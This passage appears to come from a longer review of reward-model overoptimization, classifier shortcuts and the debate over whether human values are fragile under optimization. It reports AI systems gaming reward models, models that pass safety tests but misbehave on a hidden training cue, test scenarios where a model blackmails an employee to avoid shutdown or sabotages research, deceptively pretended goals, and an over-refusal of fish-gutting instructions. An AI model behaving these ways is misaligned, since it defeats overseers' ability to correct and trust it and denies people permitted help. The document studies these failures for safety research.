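where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. For 100,000 comparisons ln M is 11.5, and for a million it is 13.8, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only about 10%. Constants that the formula leaves out affect where the ceiling lies, but not this ratio. More data therefore makes a reward model safer to optimize against, but the benefit grows very slowly.

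### Rewording the answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran perturbation tests like those for toxicity classifiers on ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including three that compare answers by generating a verdict instead of a score. They altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The edits included natural ones, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and artificial ones, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text.

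All of the models ranked answers less accurately after the edits, and some edits pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. Small and large models lost similar amounts of accuracy. In 18 of the 28 tests, the model that scored best on the original benchmark no longer did.

One of the shortcuts was formatting. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct solution puts its final number in a box, and every wrong one puts it under the heading "Answer". When researchers swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The model still usually identified the correct solution, so it was not judging by format alone, but its original accuracy overstated its mathematical ability.

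To reduce such errors, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar rewards. The loss was

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²,

where s is the human score and α sets the weight of the second term. This is close to the logit pairing that Garg and colleagues used for identity terms, except that a language model rewrites the whole answer and nobody needs a list of words. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

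| | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase training, original text | Paraphrase training, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Paraphrase training roughly halved the drop in accuracy that edits caused on chat, and it also helped with edits other than paraphrasing. However, it lowered accuracy on the original texts. On safety questions, the paraphrase-trained model's accuracy dropped less than the ordinary model's but was still lower after the edits, so the smaller drop is not an improvement. Paraphrasing alone lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 5 to 7 points in three of the four categories and by 12 on safety. Typing errors, odd punctuation and format changes lowered accuracy more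 than paraphrasing did, except on safety.

The reward model trained on paraphrases was more robust and also selected better answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The paraphrase-trained model's selections won up to 59% of comparisons with the ordinary model's. Llama-3-70B judged these comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases, so human judges would have given stronger evidence.

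### Judges with written criteria

Many developers now give a language model a rubric, a written list of criteria, and use its output as the reward. This might make shortcuts less likely, because the model doesn't have to infer what people value from thousands of their choices.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short stories. When the rubric was fixed, the judge's scores rose almost to the maximum during training, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off within a few hundred steps. A measure of repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Some stories also contained stray tokens, such as a row of symbols in the middle of a sentence about a reporter's career.

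These failures are much milder than the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from their Amazon classifier. The stories remained readable and still won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's. But the written criteria did not prevent overoptimization. When the researchers trained on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, while their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

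Their remedy has the judge compare stories in pairs and rewards each story by the share of the other stories it beats. This still separates good stories from better ones when individual scores would all be close to full marks. The program also adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, so the policy has less time to exploit any one criterion. Repetition fell to 7.5, below the original model's level. Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

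For stories, the comparisons mattered most. On a fiction benchmark, the win rate was 73.9% with both comparisons and changing criteria, 69.6% with comparisons alone, and 55.7% with changing criteria alone. For medical advice, changing the criteria without comparisons improved the score by 13.4%, nearly as much as the full method (14.6%) and well above a fixed rubric (8.3%). Motwani and colleagues point out that medical criteria are easier to check. A judge can verify whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but has to rely on impression to decide whether a story has emotional depth, and wording can influence impressions more easily. Written criteria therefore seem to help more when they are easier to check.

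### Large language models as moderators

The clearest evidence that scale reduces reliance on lexical shortcuts comes from moderation, where models classify text that nobody has optimized against them. GPT-6 Sol made few errors on HateCheck, which includes hateful texts with disguised spellings or words run together, like the edits that defeated the word-based classifiers of 2018.

Disguising words still has some effect on large models, but how much depends on the disguise. GPT-4o-mini, for example, handled altered spelling much better than code words. A model trained on enough text can recover a misspelled word because it still resembles the original. Code words don't offer that clue, so a moderator has to know the code or work it out from context.

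Written criteria seem to matter less than the model that applies them. Given the same definition of hate speech, GPT-6 Sol did far better on HateCheck than the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, and the models that Wang and Song tested did well without that definition. A definition specifies what counts as hate speech, but it doesn't give a weak model the ability to interpret a negation or recognize a quotation.

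### Tracing a toxicity decision to a token

A model that passes these tests might still use shortcuts that the tests don't cover, so another check is to look inside the model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes a toxicity classifier built from a language model's internal features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each of the language model's internal vectors from a small number of active features. The autoencoder for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 features per layer, of which only 50 or 100 can be active on any token.

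The classifier needs no further training. For each feature f, the team measured how often it was active in 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless texts:

Δ(f) = P(active | toxic) − P(active | harmless).

They kept up to ten features with the highest Δ in a layer and labelled a text toxic if any of them was active on any token. On 1,000 English texts, half of them toxic, the best layers reached an F1 above 0.90. On a real forum, where toxic comments are much rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

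An engineer can trace every decision to a feature, a layer and a token. If the classifier flagged "My neighbour is gay", the engineer could see whether a feature had become active on "gay". Occlusion gives similar information, but it requires removing the word and rerunning the model on a less natural sentence.

The rule also prevents one of the failures described earlier. Adding "love" after an insult can't turn off a feature that the insult has activated, because Qwen models process text from left to right and later words can't change the features on earlier tokens. For the same reason, a comment that quotes an insult and then objects to it stays flagged if the quotation activated a feature.

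Choosing features by Δ can still select a shortcut, because Δ measures association with the label, just as a word count does. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.2% of the others. A feature active only on that word would have a Δ of about 0.03, probably too low to rank among the top ten. A general swearing feature could rank much higher. *Qwen-Scope* shows that engineers can inspect the cues, but it doesn't establish that the cues are good, because it doesn't test the classifier on misspellings or on harmless sentences with identity terms.

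Features that the team selected on English texts also worked fairly well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They transferred better in the model with 8 billion parameters than in the one with 1.7 billion. Features tied to English spellings could hardly work in Russian, so the larger model seems to represent something more general than a list of English words. But a feature that recognized swear words in many languages would transfer just as well, and it would still flag friends who swear at each other in fun.

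## How much narrow classifiers tell us about learned concepts of human value

The policy that turned every story into a wedding did no harm beyond producing dull fiction. Some AI safety researchers fear a similar failure on a much larger scale, in which a powerful AI system learns roughly what people value, pursues that approximation, and creates a future that nobody wants. Whether the failures of toxicity and sentiment classifiers are evidence for that fear depends on how similar the two cases are.

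### The fragility claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that shares almost every human value but lacks boredom, and so might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels as if it is helping friends and making discoveries without doing either.

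Yudkowsky thinks human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless, though he doesn't think every error is fatal. He also doesn't expect intelligence to correct such an error. A system that maximizes some goal explores only while that helps it find better options, then repeats the best one it has found. Humans evolved a desire for novelty for its own sake, so a machine wouldn't necessarily have it.

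A policy that collapses onto one text is a small example of what happens when an optimizer lacks boredom, and the novelty reward that Hong and colleagues added was a crude substitute for boredom. Even a perfect reward can cause this collapse, so the collapse is little evidence about how accurately a model can learn a value from examples.

### Learned faces

Grace (2022) replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that we shouldn't expect machine learning to leave out a whole value. Programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though faces could equally be called fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget a value. Grace guesses that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down from memory. Training on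 a lot of data tends to produce smaller errors, and the boredom example doesn't show that small errors are fatal.

Grace adds that people's values differ and probably still would after long reflection, so an AI system whose values differed from yours no more than your neighbour's do might not create a worse future than your neighbour would. It then matters whether training gets close enough to human values, and nobody knows how close is enough. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its training and only pretends to share the intended goals, because its real values could be almost anything.

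*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, concedes that learned models rarely leave out part of what they model, but warns that a function that judges natural examples correctly nearly every time may fail badly on the strange ones that an enormous search turns up. Face generators avoid this problem because they produce images like the ones they learned from, rather than searching for the image that a face detector would score highest, which might not look like a face.

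The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small error. Let U(x) be the true value of an option x and V(x) its learned score. If V is never wrong by more than ε, then the option x′ with the highest score is nearly as good as the truly best option x*:

U(x′) ≥ V(x′) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

Errors are therefore harmless, even under unlimited optimization, if they are small everywhere, but they may not be if they are only small on average. In an invented example, V scores a million options whose true values are between 0 and 1, and it is exactly right about all of them except one worthless option, which it scores at 2. The average error is two millionths, and a test on 1,000 random options has a 99.9% chance of missing the mistake, but a search for the highest-scoring option will always pick the worthless one.

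Sentiment classifiers make errors of this rare, large kind, along with many ordinary ones. We can't infer from the faces which kind a learned concept of value would have, because sampling typical faces doesn't involve searching for the rare errors.

### Asking a language model what is good

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, based a related argument on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and addressed it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. Barnett agrees that people at MIRI always expected a superintelligent system to understand human values, but he argues that they also expected it to be hard to write down an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is. He reasons that GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and anyone can read them, so a successor could serve as such a function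 about as well as an average person's judgement. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) restates the optimistic view for newer models. A language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, so developers can now describe the values they want in plain English. In the 2010s, they would have had to define happiness in code. The essay calls the problem tractable rather than solved, partly because people can still trick models into abandoning the values they were given.

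Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is giving a system particular preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, compared asking GPT-4 what is good to phoning a random stranger with the same question. Both instructions are short, and he thinks neither makes much progress on alignment. Other commenters found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that uses its answers.

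Barnett's argument also has a gap. He describes the problem as specifying a function that somebody can safely optimize, but his evidence is that GPT-4 answers ordinary questions well. Many classifiers also did well on ordinary text but gave their highest scores to nonsense. GPT-6 Sol's low number of errors on HateCheck has the same limitation as evidence, because nobody had optimized those texts against it.

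### Representation, reward and behaviour

Much of this dispute conflates what a model represents, what its score rewards, and what it pursues in its behaviour. A model represents a concept if its internal activity differs between instances of the concept and other cases. A score rewards whatever raises it, including things the model may represent as bad. A model pursues an outcome in its behaviour if it keeps bringing that outcome about when circumstances change.

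Bad output after training doesn't necessarily mean that a model never learned the relevant concept. When OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the reward model had correctly learned what people disliked, but the error rewarded the policy for writing it. In the Amazon experiment, GPT-2 could continue a novel in plausible English before training, so its gibberish afterwards doesn't show that it had never learned what a story is.

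*What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies a similar distinction to a well-known finding. Language models trained to write flawed code also began to call themselves Nazis and misbehave in other ways. This suggests that a model's good behaviours are linked, perhaps through an internal direction for "goodness". Yudkowsky and Soares consider this mildly good news about fairly weak systems. But they doubt the direction matches real goodness closely enough for a superintelligence to pursue, since it might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus. They add that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it.

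Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish, which has been cited as a sign that models' moral judgements are off. The refusal looks like a lexical shortcut triggered by a violent verb, though one example can't establish the cause.

Grace's example of faces and GPT-4's answers to ethical questions are mainly evidence about representation, while Yudkowsky's and Bensinger's replies are about behaviour. Experiments that optimize text against a classifier test what kinds of text it scores highly, and they provide little evidence about representation or behaviour.

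### The inference, premise by premise

To get from toxicity and sentiment classifiers to the fragility claim, an argument needs something like these premises:

1. The classifiers learn faulty versions of the properties they are supposed to score.
2. Optimizing text against their scores exploits the faults.
3. A learned concept of human value would have similar faults.
4. Somebody, or some AI system, would optimize strongly against that concept.
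5. The optimization would then destroy most of what people value.

Premise 1 is well supported for the classifiers in most of the studies, but less well supported for the strongest language models of 2026. Premise 2 holds clearly for positive sentiment and red teaming, and less clearly for low toxicity. A KL penalty limits the damage.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, that a concept of value would have similar faults, and several differences count against that premise. Most of the classifiers are tiny compared with a modern chatbot. They learn from narrow sets of labels, whereas a large language model learns about morality from a vast amount of human writing. Toxicity labels are also noisy, so some of a toxicity classifier's errors are on cases where people disagree.

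Even a perfect toxicity score ignores whether a comment is true, useful or interesting. If a policy trained on that score writes platitudes, the reason is that the developers chose too narrow a target, not that the classifier learned toxicity badly. A concept of human value would have to include all three qualities, so a policy trained on it shouldn't fail in this way.

Premise 3 is supported by the fact that engineers fit a model to human judgements and then train another model to raise its score, whether the judgements are about rude comments or about the better of two answers. Reward models also give low scores to the names of social groups, which suggests that some faults persist when the target changes and the model is much larger. This is better evidence for the premise than any finding about toxicity classifiers, because preferences between answers are closer to a general concept of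 value.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on how people use the learned concept. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model is more likely to be exploited when its output is the training signal for another system, and less likely when the other system pursues a goal that hardly depends on that output. Millions of training steps against a language model's scores are far more likely to exploit its errors than a person asking the same model for moral advice.

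Classifier experiments can't really test premise 5, because a bad film review does almost no damage. They do show that the loss varies, with optimized text ranging from pure gibberish to readable stock praise. These results don't contradict Yudkowsky, whose claim concerns far stronger optimization than these experiments applied.

### How far the failures should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh all this. Let H be the hypothesis that even rich learned concepts of human value would fail under strong optimization, and let E be the finding that small toxicity and sentiment classifiers fail. Then

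P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

Suppose you give H a probability of 50%. If H is true, small classifiers almost certainly fail too, so let P(E | H) be 0.99. But small classifiers with noisy labels would very probably fail even if richer concepts were robust, so let P(E | not H) be 0.95. After observing E, the probability of H is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%.

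The table compares this with other possible findings. All the likelihoods are invented. A "value model" is a large model trained to score how good an outcome is.

| Finding | Probability if H is true | Probability if H is false | Belief in H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers fail | 0.99 | 0.95 | 51% |
| Small classifiers survive | 0.01 | 0.05 | 17% |
| A strong value model fails | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
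| A strong value model survives | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |

Nearly everyone should have expected small classifiers to fail under optimization, so their failure only slightly strengthens the case for H. It adds ln(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04, to the log odds of H. Had the classifiers survived, that would have been surprising and a good reason to doubt H. It would take 34 independent findings of this strength to shift the log odds as much as one failure of a strong value model. The published studies are far from independent, because so many of them use Jigsaw's comments or the same film reviews.

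How much the failures support H depends mainly on how likely they would be if H were false. Someone who thinks the main cause is the shared recipe, rather than small size or poor labels, might put this probability at 0.5 instead of 0.95. The same failures would then raise their belief in H from 50% to 66%. Among results from larger models, the progress on HateCheck favours a high number, because it suggests that size and better training remove many of the faults, but overoptimization of reward models favours a lower one.

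Optimizing text against these classifiers exposed faults that their good accuracy had hidden. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an especially clean example of this problem, in which a network had to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. Yet most axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. Random testing almost never found those points because the space had so many directions.

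Like narrow classifiers, large models can pass tests and still fail on other inputs. Qureshi, summarizing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes models that behave well on standard safety evaluations but misbehave when a prompt contains some cue from their training, such as a mention of the sea. Evaluators who don't know the cue have no reason to try it. A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that a learned value is safe to optimize, whatever the size of the model.

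### Training on answers and training on reasons

The labels for a toxicity classifier record that a comment is abusive but not why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the reasons matter when developers train a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The tests give the model the power to act in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's email and learns that an employee who is about to shut the model down is having an affair. The tests measure how often the model commits blackmail, sabotages research or frames someone for a crime.

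The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. They then tried responses that also discussed the ethics of the choice. Finally, they used a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
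| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row removed only a third of the misbehaviour, even though every example shows the right action in a situation much like the test. Adding reasons removed most of the rest. The advice looked much less like the test, but it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about a twenty-eighth as much data. The quality of the advice mattered more than its format. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

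Doing well on one test didn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on such dilemmas. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice had the best overall result on a broader automated assessment.

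This weakens the comparison with classifiers. If a model generalizes poorly from bare answers and much better from answers with reasons, some of the classifiers' faults may come from how little their labels convey. Developers who teach a concept of value through explanations might then avoid faults that adding many more toxicity labels wouldn't fix. The reasons here were the explanations in the model's visible answers. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

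One result supports the other side. When the researchers selected the training responses with the preference model that Anthropic used to score Claude's answers, misbehaviour fell even less than in the 15% row of the table. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an AI system should behave in such situations, which would mean that a large, carefully trained scorer misjudged an unfamiliar kind of case before anybody had optimized hard against it.

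The study also illustrates the gap between representing values and acting on them. After training on documents about Claude's principles, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. They had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to themselves. But the study measures behaviour on a finite set of tests, so it doesn't show whether a score based on the same principles would remain reliable if a policy were trained to maximize it.

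### Experiments that would tell us more

A more informative experiment would have a result that is likely if rich concepts are fragile and unlikely if they aren't. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano made predictions of this sort in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reproduces. Yudkowsky expected models trained by gradient descent to keep "squiggles", odd errors that a powerful search can find, and thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that a model needs more capacity and data to be right about every small variation of an input than about most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

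The best evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained classifiers to resist small changes to images, then searched for somewhat larger changes that would fool them. These were still modest, measuring up to 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. People who saw the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their judgements, but random changes of the same size had no effect on them. The classifiers had apparently learned something close to human vision. The essay treats this as a sign that Christiano may be right.

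One commenter on the essay doubts that adversarial training extends to human values. It needs a rule for which changes an adversary may make, and assumes that a slightly changed image keeps its label. There is no obvious equivalent for a plan that could alter the world in any way.

A comparable experiment on text could train value models of increasing size, with and without adversarial training, on judgements of whole answers. Researchers would optimize a policy against each model and have people rate its answers, rather than rely on a gold reward model that may share the value model's faults. The results would favour Yudkowsky's prediction if people's ratings began to fall at about the same KL divergence regardless of the value model's size, and Christiano's if the fall began at higher divergences as the models grew and eventually disappeared.

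Another experiment could train two value models on the same human preferences between answers, but give only one of them people's reasons for those preferences. The findings on Claude suggest that the model given reasons would make fewer errors in new situations, but researchers would need to optimize text against both models to learn whether its highest scores are more trustworthy.

Researchers could also examine representation, reward and behaviour in the same system. The Gemma reward model that gave a very high score to an ungrammatical string started out as a language model, and researchers could ask that language model whether the string is a sensible answer. If it answered no, the concept would be intact and the fault would lie in how training turned the concept into a score. Developers could then hope to repair the score without teaching the model anything new about value. If it answered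 yes, the concept itself would also be at fault.

All of these experiments rely on human ratings, but optimized inputs can mislead people too. The altered photographs changed people's judgements as well as the classifiers', at least when people only glanced at them. A policy optimized for long enough might similarly produce answers that people rate highly but would reject after more thought. Raters would therefore need time to check the answers, and some of the scoring should depend on facts that the policy can't influence, such as whether its advice worked.
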